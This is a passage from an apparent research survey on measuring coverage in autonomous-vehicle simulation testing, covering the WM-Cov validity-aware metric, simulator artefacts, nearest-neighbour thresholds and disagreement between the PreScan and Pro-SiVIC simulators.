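A simulated crash may result from a simulator error or from another vehicle doing something no driver could avoid, so it may not reveal a fault in the car being tested. Li and colleagues collect several examples of crashes caused by other vehicles. With one test method, other vehicles were at fault in all 1,109 accidents. A manual analysis of the tool AV-Fuzzer found them at fault in 151 of 192.

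*WM-Cov* makes validity a condition of coverage for simulators that generate traffic and camera images as the car drives. These simulators can go wrong in more ways than a replayed scene. *WM-Cov* separates three levels of coverage. Requested coverage counts the conditions the tester asked for, realised coverage counts those that occurred, and valid coverage counts only those with plausible evidence that isn't a duplicate. If a tester requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and the simulator produces a dry afternoon with no pedestrians, only requested coverage goes up.

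The gap between the levels can be wide. In a trial with two driving programs, 304 of 360 requested runs completed. In a separate pool of 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator, 690 were artefacts (simulation errors, such as an emergency stop at a broken edge of the map), 230 were valid failures of the car, and 299 were valid close calls.

The researchers then selected 100 events from this pool in several ways:

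| Selection rule | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.6% | 15 | 55 |
| Highest risk | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| Highest coverage | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| *WM-Cov* | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Selecting for coverage alone gave the best coverage score, but more than half of the selected events were simulator errors. *WM-Cov* scored 1.4 points lower on coverage, while nearly all the events it selected were valid failures. Its selection rule adds risk, realism and new valid coverage, then subtracts penalties for repetition and likely artefacts.

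Two features of the experiment make this result look better than it is. The rule penalises events that someone has already labelled as artefacts, which makes them easy to avoid. The coverage score also counts the validity label as a feature, so including an artefact appears to increase a set's coverage. A score based only on valid events would allow a better comparison.

Validity alone is not enough either. In a second pool, built to imitate the output of a generative simulator, selecting the most realistic events admitted no artefacts but found only three of the six failure modes. *WM-Cov* found all six and also admitted no artefacts.

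### How close counts as the same

All these methods depend on a decision about how similar two failures must be to count as one. In the example with six true failures, the same four tests from the repetitive method cover 33% with k = 1, 50% with k = 2 and 100% with k = 5. Coverage reaches 100% with k = 5 because every neighbourhood then extends to the farthest true failure.

With 1,000 true failures, k = 5 gives much less undeserved credit, but rare kinds still have this problem. If a kind of failure has five or fewer examples in the sample, the fifth-nearest neighbour of each one belongs to another kind. Each example's neighbourhood then extends as far as that other kind, so a method can get credit for a rare kind of crash without producing it.

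Testers can tune a threshold to human judgement, as Humeniuk and colleagues did using about 100 crashes that people had sorted by hand. This is sensible if people agree, but when *WM-Cov* checked 141 labels against a second set, only 41% matched. Cohen's kappa was 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two sets matched perfectly on which events were artefacts and differed mostly on which were duplicates. Reporting results at several thresholds would show whether a method's lead depends on the threshold chosen.

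### Finding enough true failures

Nearest-neighbour coverage also needs a trusted sample of true failures, and collecting one can take far more computation than running the tests being evaluated. For the lunar lander, Delecki and colleagues ran two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. For the south scenario at the intersection, Wang and colleagues needed 707 million simulations to find 1,028 crashes. Running this many simulations is possible with simple simulators, but hardly with one that renders realistic camera images, so such a sample has the same limited use as a full-pool list.

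A sample of 1,000 also has a 37% chance of missing a kind of crash that makes up one in 1,000 failures. And the sample may include crashes that don't matter. In the south scenario, some of the true crashes that the diffusion model missed involved odd steering after the collision. Missing these crashes lowers the model's coverage, even though they reveal little about the car's safety.

"True" here means true in one simulator, with one assumed pattern of sensor errors. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Of 229 scenarios that were unsafe in PreScan, only 78 (34%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. Of 236 that were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) were also unsafe in PreScan. A test set could therefore cover nearly all the failures in one simulator and still consist mostly of scenarios that are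 safe in the other.
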